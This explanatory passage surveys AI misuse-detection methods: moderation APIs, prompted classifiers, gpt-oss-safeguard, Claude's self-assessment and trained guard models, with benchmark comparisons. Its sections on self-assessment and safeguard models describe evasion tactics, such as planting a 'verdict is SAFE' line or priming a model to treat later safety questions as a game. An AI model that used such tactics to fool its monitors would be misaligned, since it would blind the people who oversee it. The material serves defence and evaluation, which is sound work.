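The classifier was usually confident when it scored unfamiliar attacks. It ignores words that were absent from its training data, and an attack's remaining words may look harmless. The score might then be 0.1 instead of 0.5, so the cascade lets the prompt through without calling Mamba. The team calls this "confident miscalibration" and reports that it affected 2,307 of the 3,196 unfamiliar attacks (72.2%).

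That figure looks too high. Mamba later caught 397 of those 2,307 attacks, and the cascade would have passed them to Mamba only if LightGBM's confidence was low. LightGBM therefore confidently missed at most 1,910, or 60% of the unfamiliar attacks. Those misses still left the cascade catching only 40%, whereas Mamba alone caught 97.5%.

Widening the range of scores that count as doubtful from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65 raised the cascade's F1 from 0.478 to 0.573, a small improvement. Widening it much further would send a large share of traffic to the expensive model and lose the saving. Measuring how much of a prompt consists of unknown word fragments might work better as a warning sign. Majhi and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it.

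The paper also presents the CPU classifiers as good at handling disguised text, with an F1 of 0.948 for LightGBM against 0.687 for Gemma. But its appendices report an F1 of only about 0.35 for LightGBM on disguised text. The most likely explanation is that one version of LightGBM was trained on disguised examples and the other was not. If so, the higher figure shows only that the classifier can learn to detect disguises it was trained on.

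### Where a cheap check is enough

Simple detectors work well when what they are looking for has a fixed form. Personal data such as telephone numbers is a good example. In Majhi and colleagues' test, LightGBM had an F1 of 0.990 at detecting it and Gemma 0.997, and an even simpler classifier that used only 100 words or word pairs reached 0.988. (Flagging everything would have scored 0.938, because most of the test items contained personal data.)

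Rules can also check the format of an answer, and the Frontier Model Forum mentions regular expressions for this purpose. If an application expects a date, a rule can reject any other output, including harmful instructions, without needing examples of attacks.

Rule-based filters are also useful because they are fast and predictable. A developer who discovers a jailbreak that always contains the same odd string can block that string at once and train a better detector later. A regex adds so little delay that the developer can run it on every message. An attacker can get around the block by changing the string, so it is only a temporary measure.

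### Moderation services and severity filters

Many businesses get their filters from the company that hosts the model. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, for example, takes a text or an image and returns a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm, along with an overall verdict. OpenAI published the method behind it in 2022. Much of the early work went into training data. OpenAI reported that adding 69,000 selected synthetic examples to one early version raised its average precision on hateful content, measured across all thresholds, from 0.417 to 0.551.

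In September 2024, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a version of the moderation endpoint built on GPT-4o, then one of the company's main language models. The previous version was also based on a GPT model. Despite its simple output, the endpoint is therefore a trained classifier that runs on a language model, and it does not share the weaknesses of word counting.

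By late 2026, the endpoint covered 13 categories, six of which also applied to images. Customers can now request the scores together with a model's answer, but if the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only after the last word, so an application that shows text as it appears cannot use them to stop a harmful answer midway. OpenAI advises customers to treat the scores as signals rather than block automatically, partly because a refusal that discusses harmful content can trigger a flag. In 2024, OpenAI told developers that a threshold set for one model should work much the same on the next, but OpenAI now warns in its documentation that they may need to recalibrate.

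Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, uses four main categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grades content in each as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft describes the detectors as "neural multiclass classification models", which may or may not be language models. It trained and tested the text versions in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others.

The customer chooses the severity at which the filter acts. For models in its catalogue, Microsoft sets the default at medium for text and low for images. At medium, mild violence in a story normally passes. The "low" setting blocks the most content, although Microsoft's own table calls it the least restrictive. If the filter fails or takes too long, Azure completes the request without filtering and reports the problem in an error field, which the customer's software has to check.

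Neither company's list has a category for biological weapons or hacking. OpenAI's "illicit" category covers advice on committing crimes, and Microsoft's definition of violence includes instructions for causing mass harm, so both services may catch an explicit request. A neutrally worded technical question about growing a pathogen is much harder for them to catch, because it doesn't have to mention a crime, a victim or a weapon.

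## Language models prompted to act as classifiers

Developers can use a general language model as a classifier by describing what they want to catch and asking the model whether a text fits the description. A model used this way, with no extra training for the task, is called a prompted classifier. It is more likely than a word list to recognise a neutrally worded question about growing a pathogen, because it has learned some biology and can infer what the answer would be useful for.

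### From a written policy to a verdict

The developer first writes a policy that defines what counts as a violation and, ideally, what doesn't. A program then combines the policy, the text to be judged and an instruction about the form of the answer into one prompt. Here is an invented example for a video-game forum:

> Decide whether the post below breaks this rule.
>
> Rule: Posts may not help anyone cheat in online matches. Helping includes linking to cheating software, explaining how to install or hide it, and offering it for sale. Complaining about cheaters is allowed.
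>
> Post: "Third match tonight ruined by someone shooting through walls. How do these people not get banned?"
>
> Give one sentence of reasoning, then write VIOLATION or SAFE.

The model might reply:

> The writer complains about cheaters and gives no help with cheating. SAFE

The program reads only the last word, and the forum's software determines what happens next. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the same arrangement for an OpenAI model. The policy goes into the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and an added line tells the model to end with one of the two words.

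A keyword filter would probably have flagged "shooting". The prompted classifier avoids that mistake, but its verdicts depend heavily on the wording of the rule. If the rule banned *discussing* cheating, the same complaint would be a violation. The rule also doesn't settle every case. "Last month's tool still works after the patch" contains no link, instructions or offer, yet it is useful to a cheater. The model has to guess whether the post breaks the rule, and a slightly different phrasing could change the guess. The forum can fix this by adding "confirming that a cheat still works" to the rule, and the new rule applies from the next post onwards.

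### Getting a score instead of a verdict

A one-word verdict gives the developer no threshold to adjust. If the developer can see the model's probabilities, there is a way around this. A language model generates text by giving every possible next token a probability. The program can ask a yes-or-no question ("Does this text break the rule?") and, instead of letting the model write, read off the probabilities of the two answers:

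$$s=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}.$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.18 and "no" 0.72, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words, the score is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.72) = 0.2. Computing the score takes a single pass through the model and generates no text, so it uses less compute than asking for an explanation.

The score is only useful if the model is less sure when it is wrong. Churchill (2026), in *A 4B model caught every bad answer*, describes a model that was confident in its mistakes. He used a small Google model, Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, to reject poor answers before they reached his firm's more expensive quality check, and read the score from the probabilities of the words "KILL" and "PASS". On a small set of answers labelled by people, the model caught all the bad ones but also rejected half the good ones. It gave each of these wrong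 rejections a probability of at least 0.95, so raising the threshold to 0.95 would not have let any of them through. The test was of quality control, not misuse detection, but the same confidence in wrong answers made cascades built on word-counting classifiers miss so many attacks.

Letting the model reason before it answers also makes the score less informative. Once a model has written several sentences arguing that a text is harmless, it will usually give "no" a probability close to 1, even if the probability would have been lower before the reasoning. Developers who want both an explanation and a usable score can ask the model to rate severity or priority on a scale.

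### Using a model without training it

The idea of having a language model check a language model's answers is almost as old as public chatbots. The 2023 paper *LLM Self Defense* proposed pasting a model's response into a new prompt and asking another instance of a model whether the text was harmful. It reported that this reduced the success rate of the attacks tested on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to almost zero. The second instance read the response but not the jailbreak that had produced it, so the attacker's framing could not influence the verdict in the same way.

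A later forum post, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, reports relatively good detection from general models with only a basic prompt. The title refers to a well-known claim in AI research that general methods with more computing power eventually beat specialised ones. The post argues that misuse detection "is also a capability", so a more powerful model should be a better detector. This is plausible for harm that takes knowledge to recognise. But a company has to pay for each check, so the most powerful model may not be the best choice for every message.

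Prompting is especially convenient for searching old conversations, because nobody is waiting for an answer. Anthropic had to run such a search after an internal setting turned off the blocking and logging of its biological-weapons filters on contractors' conversations with its models. It could then find harmful conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to flag harmful biological content and ran it over every message that a person had sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

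No team of reviewers could have read that much text, and Anthropic needed no labelled examples to start. But the result is a count of flags rather than of harmful conversations. The search also covered only what people had written, so it could miss a conversation in which only the model's reply was dangerous.

### Models that read a policy at run time

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that, unlike general models, are trained specifically to apply somebody else's rules. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with an ordinary trained classifier, which learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy behind the labels. The classifier has to infer the rules from what the harmful examples have in common, so if the rules change, someone has to relabel examples and train it again. The gpt-oss-safeguard models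 receive the policy together with each text, reason about how the policy applies, and return a conclusion along with their reasoning.

OpenAI made the gpt-oss-safeguard models by further training its general gpt-oss models, and they come in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. They fall between prompted and trained classifiers, because OpenAI trained them to apply policies but a customer can give them a new policy without training anything. They are an open version of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI built that tool by giving a model policies and content to label, and rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts.

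OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two safeguard models with Safety Reasoner, the general model GPT-5-thinking, and the gpt-oss models they are based on. In the internal test, each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it classified the text correctly under all of them.

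| | Right on all policies | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column understate how well the models judge individual policies, because a model has to judge every policy correctly for its answer to count. If a test used five policies and a model judged each one correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right only about 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't convert the 46.3% into an accuracy per policy. The comparison between models is more informative. The extra training added almost 14 points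 to the larger model's score when it had to apply several policies, but only about 2.5 points of F1 on either public set. Size mattered less, since the 20-billion-parameter version did as well as the larger one on both public sets and was less than three points behind on the internal test. A business with a single fairly simple policy therefore has little reason to pay for the bigger model.

The F1 figures also partly measure how well the policy matches the labels. For ToxicChat, OpenAI wrote a short prompt adapted from its own policies, but the data set's creators had labelled the messages by their own idea of toxicity. When the two differ, a model can follow its policy perfectly and still lose points. OpenAI published no false positive rates, so these results do not show how often the models would interrupt ordinary users. They also do not show much about weapons or hacking, because the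 messages labelled toxic in ToxicChat are mostly offensive rather than dangerous, and OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data when it trained the models.

OpenAI cautions that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, so it may be worth training one for a complicated risk. It also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can take too much time and computing power to run on everything a large platform handles. OpenAI recommends the prompted approach where a harm is new or changing, where the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, where there are too few examples to train on, or where a good explanation is worth waiting for.

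OpenAI wants the models' written reasoning to remain a useful guide to how they reach a verdict, so it did not train them to make that reasoning look acceptable. As a result, the reasoning can include invented content, such as wording that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. A moderator should check that the rule cited in the reasoning exists before relying on it to close an account.

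In the same report, OpenAI tested whether a user message could make a model write "access granted" when the system message forbade it. The larger safeguard model resisted in 72.8% of cases and the smaller one in 51.2%, both worse than the gpt-oss models they came from (78.0% and 63.9%). OpenAI considers such tests less important here because ordinary users are not supposed to chat with these models, but a classifier reads text that an attacker may have written, and the attacker can include a sentence claiming that the correct verdict is SAFE. The test involved no policy, so it doesn't measure how often that trick would work, but the results suggest that anyone using the smaller model should try the trick before relying on the model.

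### What each check costs

A prompted classifier has to read the policy and the text every time. If the policy has $P$ tokens, the exchange $E$ and the model's reasoning and verdict $R$, one check costs

$$c=p_{\text{in}}(P+E)+p_{\text{out}}R,$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices of a token that the model reads and a token that it writes.

In this example, a request is 500 tokens long, and the answer and the policy are 1,000 tokens each. Reading costs $1 per million tokens and writing costs $5. These are round numbers and not any company's list prices, but only the cost of the check relative to the answer matters here. At these prices, answering a million such requests costs $5,500.

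| Checking a million exchanges | Cost | Added to the cost of answering |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, 300 tokens of reasoning and verdict | $4,000 | 73% |
| Same model, one-token verdict | $2,505 | 46% |
| Model at a tenth of the price, 300 tokens of reasoning and verdict | $400 | 7% |

Leaving out the reasoning saves only a limited amount, because the model still has to read 2,500 tokens. With a 5,000-token policy, even a one-token verdict would cost more than the answer. Many providers charge less for text repeated across requests, which would lower the cost of reading the policy but not the exchange.

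Checking less content saves more. OpenAI runs small classifiers first and sends Safety Reasoner only the content they flag. If they flagged 2% of exchanges, the $4,000 in the table would fall to $80, plus the cost of the small classifiers. Even so, OpenAI has used up to 16% of total computing power on safety reasoning in some launches. It tends to start a new model with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the model.

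Reasoning also takes time. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs three seconds to write 300 tokens of reasoning, and users will notice the delay if the answer is held until the classifier finishes. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner alongside the conversation, so the answer appears without delay and the system can step in later if it finds a problem, though the user may have read some of the harmful text by then.

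### Claude's self-assessment

Much of the cost comes from having a second model read a conversation that the first has already read. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) describes a way to avoid this, in which Claude assesses each conversation itself immediately after replying.

When Claude finishes a response, the system adds a short instruction to the end of the conversation, such as a request to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then writes a short assessment stating whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, with one sentence explaining the judgement. Claude records harm and refusal separately, so it can flag a conversation even if it complied with the request.

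The user never sees the assessment. Business Today reports that it is used for offline review and does not block anything, so Anthropic still depends on its real-time safeguards to stop harmful answers. Self-assessment has run since June 2026, covers a large part of Claude's traffic and is available on every Claude model released since Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says it collects no additional data for self-assessment, although it may keep flagged conversations for investigation.

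#### Why it costs so little

As a language model reads a text, it computes intermediate results for each token and stores them in the key-value (KV) cache. When it writes the next token, it uses these results instead of processing the earlier text again. The self-assessment instruction comes at the end of the conversation, so Claude reuses the cached results for the conversation and processes only the instruction and the few tokens of its assessment.

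The advantage grows with the length of the conversation. If a conversation has 20 turns of 1,500 tokens each, a separate classifier that rereads everything after every turn processes $1{,}500\times(1+2+\dots+20)=315{,}000$ tokens to check a 30,000-token conversation. The classifier could keep its own cache, but it would still have to process the whole conversation once.

*অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a report on the system in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, says each check uses ten extra tokens and increases computing by less than 2%. With the prices assumed above, a 30-token instruction and a ten-token reply would add about 1.5% to the cost of an answer, so the claim is believable. Ten tokens are too few for all five parts of an assessment, so the figure probably describes the usual case, in which Claude finds nothing and says so briefly.

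The newspaper compares this with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards and up to 16% for OpenAI's. The comparison makes self-assessment look better than it is, because self-assessment never blocks anything and so does not replace blocking filters.

#### What the 78% means

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. All three figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes.

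Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment catches 78% of those 800, or 624. It might also catch all, some or none of the 200 that the stronger classifier missed, so its true recall could be anywhere from 62.4% to 82.4%. If the stronger classifier also raises false alarms, the ones that self-assessment correctly leaves unflagged count as misses.

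The measured false positive rate may be too high, because this comparison counts a harmful conversation as a false alarm if only self-assessment flags it. Such cases probably occur, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

Even taken at face value, a 1% false positive rate is too high for a system that blocks. It is ten times the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed on ordinary conversations. If the stronger classifier flagged 1,000 conversations in a million (an invented figure), the weaker one would flag 780 of those and nearly 10,000 others, a precision of about 7%. Reviewers can cope with this by starting with the highest priority scores, where the two classifiers also agree more often.

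Claude's self-assessment also seems to rely on some training for the task, not just on a prompt. According to Prothom Alo, Anthropic's researchers removed certain examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, and Claude still caught 90% of those threats. That is encouraging for detecting new kinds of misuse, but fraud and hacking are well covered in the text of a model trained on much of the internet, so a kind of harm that nobody has yet written about would be a harder test.

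#### Can a deceived model report itself?

One objection to Claude's self-assessment is that an attacker who has persuaded Claude to help may also have persuaded it that the help is harmless. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. He argues that small moderation models understand less but have not been persuaded by the attacker's prompt. He expects companies to keep some fixed controls that no model can be persuaded to drop.

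The objection is strong, because *LLM Self Defense* gave the second instance only the response, whereas self-assessment happens in the same conversation, with the whole jailbreak still in context. An attacker who knows about the system can prepare for it, for example by telling Claude early on that any later question about safety is part of a game. Planted instructions can also mislead a separate classifier that reads the full exchange, but that classifier has not already gone along with the attacker for many turns.

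On the other hand, an attacker now has to get the model both to answer and to judge that answer safe, and a prompt designed to do the first may not do the second. The 78% and 94% figures don't show how much this helps, because they measure agreement with another classifier, not success against people trying to fool the system. Business Today reports that Anthropic accepts that self-assessment may miss harm when users deliberately try to evade it. Self-assessment is best suited to catching the many people who misuse a model without hiding it well, and as an extra layer it can only add to what the other safeguards catch.

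### Harm spread over many requests

Even with an excellent policy prompt, a classifier can miss an attack split into ordinary questions, especially if each question comes in a new conversation. Self-assessment catches the simplest version, where all the questions come in one conversation, because the model is given the whole conversation. It isn't given the user's other conversations.

Combining many weak signals can help detect misuse. At a false positive rate of 1%, an account with 1,000 harmless conversations would get about ten flags, so an account of the same size with 300 flags stands out even if no single flag is convincing. Some honest users, such as security researchers, will also have far more than ten. In August 2026, Anthropic's self-assessment found a concentration of this kind, identifying more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse that were linked to a single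 customer. Prothom Alo reports that Anthropic referred them to law enforcement.

Finding patterns across requests requires someone to store them, and some business customers have contracts under which Anthropic retains nothing. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a service for these customers that entered public beta in November 2026. The conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage while Anthropic's automated monitoring looks for patterns across them. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) gives an example of what the monitoring is meant to find. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, attackers divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials from one session to the next.

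When the monitoring finds something suspicious, it opens a "Safety Case" that lists the type of harm and the relevant transcripts. The customer's security team reads those transcripts and reports back, while Anthropic sees the monitoring data but not the conversations. This works well for a bank whose employee or AI agent misbehaves, but much less well if the customer is the attacker, because then only the attacker can read the transcripts.

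## Trained guard models

A prompted classifier must process its policy again for every check. A developer with enough labelled examples can instead fine-tune a model (train it further on one task) until its weights encode the policy. Each check then requires processing less text, and a much smaller model may be good enough. Trained classifiers that anyone can download are often called guard models.

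### From labelled examples to a classifier

*ShieldGemma* (2024), a Google team's report on its own guard models, describes the process in detail. The team began with a harm taxonomy, which lists and defines the kinds of harm the models should recognise. It covered six kinds: sexually explicit material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence and obscenity. The definitions include exceptions, so sex education, for instance, does not count as sexually explicit.

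The team then had Gemini write 100,000 examples, half of them requests and half requests with responses, and added about 34,000 variations and excerpts from an existing data set. Labelling them all would have been expensive, so the team selected 15,000, favouring those for which an existing model's predictions were least certain. Three people labelled each example, and the team used the majority label. It trained on 10,500 examples and kept the rest for testing.

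Each training example looks much like the prompts in the previous section. It contains the definition of one harm, the text to be judged and a question whose answer is "Yes" or "No". Training adjusts the model's weights to make the labelled answer more probable, usually by minimising a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For a text $x$ whose label consists of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the loss is

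$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token of the label after reading the text and the label's earlier tokens. For a one-token label, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes change the weights most.

Alternatively, the developer can replace the part of the model that produces words with a numeric output layer, often called a classification head. The rest of the model turns the text into a list of numbers $h$, and the head turns $h$ into one score between 0 and 1:

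$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\big[y\log s+(1-y)\log(1-s)\big].$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and the label $y$ is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. This loss is also the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so the two designs learn in much the same way, but they differ in what they can return.

### Labels and scores

A head returns a number, which the developer can compare with any threshold. A model that writes "Yes" or "No" can offer the same flexibility if the developer reads off the probabilities of the two words. *ShieldGemma* computes its score as

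$$\frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T}+\alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T}+e^{LL(\text{No})/T}+2\alpha},$$

where $LL$ is the logarithm of a word's probability. Raising $T$ or $\alpha$ pulls the score towards 0.5. With $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the values the team used in its main tests, this is the same formula as for a prompted classifier.

Written labels can also include more than a verdict. HaloGuard 1.0, a small guard model, chooses from 75 labels that each combine a verdict with a type of harm, and it can return more than one label. Each label has its own threshold, so a customer can be stricter about weapons than about medical advice.

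The disadvantage is that a model trained to write labels can still write other things. Young (2025) tested ten open guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* and found that two sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its outputs and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. These rates are approximate because Young searched automatically for long, conversational replies and checked only a sample by hand. A classification head cannot fail this way because it cannot produce text.

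### Scoring a response as it appears

A head can also score every token of a response in a single pass, which suits it to streaming. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models that Alibaba released in 2025, uses this method. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the loss for a response covers every token, while the loss for a request covers only the last token because the whole request is available from the start.

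Token-by-token training needs labels that show where the harm begins. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard for responses that treats every token before that point as safe and every token from it onwards as unsafe. The guard stops a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. Given the invented scores 0.3, 0.8, 0.4, 0.75 and 0.72, it would continue past the isolated 0.8 and stop at the fifth token.

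The developers found that the first version of their guard had largely learned to classify the request and ignore the response. They tested it on pairs in which the same request had one safe and one unsafe response, and it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Random guessing would have got both right in 25%. The cause was the training data, in which 97.8% of unsafe responses were harmful from the first word, so the guard rarely needed more than the request.

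Lenin and colleagues then trained it on another 106,043 responses. About half were unsafe, and half of the unsafe ones became harmful only partway through. They averaged the weights of the old and new versions. By their own measurements, average F1 on six test sets rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, with 38% fewer false positives. The best streaming version of Qwen3Guard had an average F1 2.6 points lower. When one high-end GPU checks 64 responses at once, checking each token takes 0.37 milliseconds per response, too little for a reader to notice.

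### From Llama Guard to HaloGuard

Meta's Llama Guard established the basic design in 2023, using one fine-tuned language model to check requests and responses against a taxonomy. ShieldGemma and WildGuard followed in 2024. WildGuard also judges whether a response is a refusal, which is useful because the same request can lead to either a refusal or a harmful answer. Llama Guard 4, from 2025, has 12 billion parameters. *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that it accepts images as well as text.

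Training sets for guard models have grown far more than the models have. *TRACE* (2026) lists 10,500 training examples for ShieldGemma, 86,759 for WildGuard and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard, whose largest version has only 8 billion parameters.

HaloGuard 1.0, released in July 2026 by the company Astroware AI, checks only requests and comes in versions with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. The developers put most of their effort into its 1.23 million training prompts. They wrote 46 policies, divided them into 2,940 narrow subcategories and had language models generate prompts for each, a method they took from Anthropic's classifiers. They also generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary for every harmful subcategory. For example, prompts about committing arson share words such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern" with prompts about investigating fires. A model that treated those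 words as proof of arson would wrongly flag the investigator. The developers also applied disguises such as role-play to both kinds of prompt, so a disguise alone is not a sign of harm.

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the smaller version of its guard model averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. The best competitor in the comparison, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard-Qwen, averaged 87.0%. Training HaloGuard took eight hours on two GPUs. The larger version averaged about 92%. The paper lists its false positive rate as 4.7% in one table and 3.5% in another.

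These are the developers' own figures. They did not train HaloGuard on the test portions of the benchmarks, but they modelled some of its training prompts on the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and NVIDIA's Aegis, so those prompts resemble several of the tests in style.

### When taxonomies disagree

A guard model's benchmark score also depends on how closely its definition of harm matches the benchmark's. HaloGuard gives a plain insult a harm score near zero because the insult doesn't request anything harmful, while ToxicChat labels offensive messages as toxic. OpenAI's moderation set has a separate category for self-harm and ShieldGemma's taxonomy doesn't, so the Google team used OpenAI's definitions instead of its own when it tested on that set.

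Qwen3Guard handles such disagreements with a third label, "controversial". Its strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe and its loose mode counts them as safe. A customer can switch between the two without retraining. The table combines F1 scores for requests from *OpenGuardrails* (2025) and *HaloGuard 1.0*:

| | ToxicChat | OpenAI's 2022 set | Aegis | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
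| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 51.3% | 73.5% | 67.8% | 73.0% |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 72.9% | 80.5% | 69.0% | 54.3% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 70.8% | 72.1% | 89.4% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 68.9% | 68.8% | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 82.8% | 81.3% | 76.0% | 85.6% |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (0.8B) | 83.5% | 83.7% | 86.7% | 95.9% |

Switching Qwen3Guard between strict and loose mode changes its score by 14 points on ToxicChat and by 15 points in the opposite direction on Aegis. Its average over the six benchmarks in *OpenGuardrails* barely changes, from 83.9% in strict mode to 84.3% in loose mode.

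HaloGuard's developers compared their model only with Qwen3Guard's strict mode. On the same six benchmarks, HaloGuard averages 89.6%, a lead of 5.7 points. Picking Qwen3Guard's better mode for each benchmark would raise its average to 88.3% and cut the lead to 1.3 points. Nobody can pick modes with hindsight in deployment, but the calculation suggests that most of the gap comes from the models' different definitions of harmful content. A business choosing a guard model should label a few hundred of its own borderline cases and see which model's results best match those labels.

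The scores for the older models are identical in both papers. The developers probably copied them from a single set of measurements, so the match does not independently confirm the scores.

### Guards that reason before answering

GuardReasoner, a guard model from 2025, writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Its training set has 127,544 examples with 460,659 reasoning steps. Reasoning first makes it more accurate than some older guard models but very slow, because each check takes nearly 270 tokens of reasoning.

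In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the benefit of reasoning without writing it out. They started from GuardReasoner and trained it in three stages, each replacing one part of the written reasoning with hidden steps. In a hidden step, the model feeds its internal numbers back in as its next input instead of turning them into a word. The hidden steps end when the model predicts that no more are needed.

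| | Average F1 over three tasks | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 81.7% | 74 ms |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 84.0% | 792 ms |
| RealGuard (8B) | 84.9% | 57 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (4B), loose | 84.5% | 54 ms |

The three tasks are spotting harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals. RealGuard is about 14 times as fast as GuardReasoner and slightly more accurate, but a Qwen3Guard model half its size does almost as well without reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter RealGuard also averages only 1.6 hidden reasoning steps per check. Much of its accuracy therefore probably comes from training on written reasoning, and little from reasoning during the check.

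CoLaGuard, an earlier guard model described in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), reasons in hidden steps that a moderator cannot read. RealGuard also reasons this way, but adds a separate small model that uses the text and the hidden steps to write an explanation on request. Language models judged up to 87.7% of these explanations acceptable. An acceptable explanation can still differ from the actual cause of the verdict, so moderators should treat it as a guide to the case rather than a record of how the guard decided.

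### Independent comparisons

Young found much worse performance than the developers reported. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, many of which presented a request as business or research.

| | Harmful prompts caught | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 82.0% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 78.0% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
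| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 49.9% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 32.2% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 21.8% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Nearly all the new prompts were harmful by Young's labels, while many of the public ones were harmless, so the last two columns are not strictly comparable. But the totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones, so the different mix of prompts does not explain its fall. It may have seen the public prompts in training, or it may handle the new style badly. Young acknowledges that the test does not show which explanation is right. The version of Qwen3Guard that Mo and colleagues trained also did much worse on data from new sources.

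Some of the new prompts are also not clearly harmful. One is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a guard could reasonably let through. The 33.8% therefore reflects some disagreement about what is harmful as well as missed attacks. Granite Guardian's accuracy fell the least on new prompts, but it was already low, and the model also blocked about a quarter of the harmless prompts in the whole test.

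*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is a broader comparison of 33 systems from 17 developers, including general models prompted to act as classifiers. None of the three authors works for a company that sells guard models. The best guard models and the best general models both caught 93–96% of plain harmful requests and responses, with no significant difference between the two groups. The typical guard model was about five times as fast.

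This differs from *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, an earlier study from the same project, in which general models consistently outperformed five commercial detection systems. The newer study covers many more systems, including recent guard models, which may explain the change. General models still did better on jailbreaks, with a higher median detection rate on three of the four data sets and fewer false alarms. Two specialised detectors led on prompt injection.

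The 93–96% applies to easy cases, because Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline requests. Their request set also has only 300 harmless prompts, so a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests in general. Both comparisons came out before HaloGuard 1.0, so they cannot confirm its scores.

### Languages other than English

Guard models trained mostly in English can miss a harmful request in another language that they would catch in English. Adding translations to the training data can cause false positives. HaloGuard's developers at first translated only harmful prompts, and the model learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The developers then translated both harmful and harmless prompts into 46 languages.

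This only partly solved the problem. On the developers' own multilingual test, the smaller HaloGuard wrongly flagged 16.2% of harmless prompts in European languages and Hebrew, 22.5% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, and 68.5% in Indian languages and Nepali. It missed only 1% to 9% of harmful prompts in each group, but a detector that flags about two thirds of harmless prompts is of little use for blocking.

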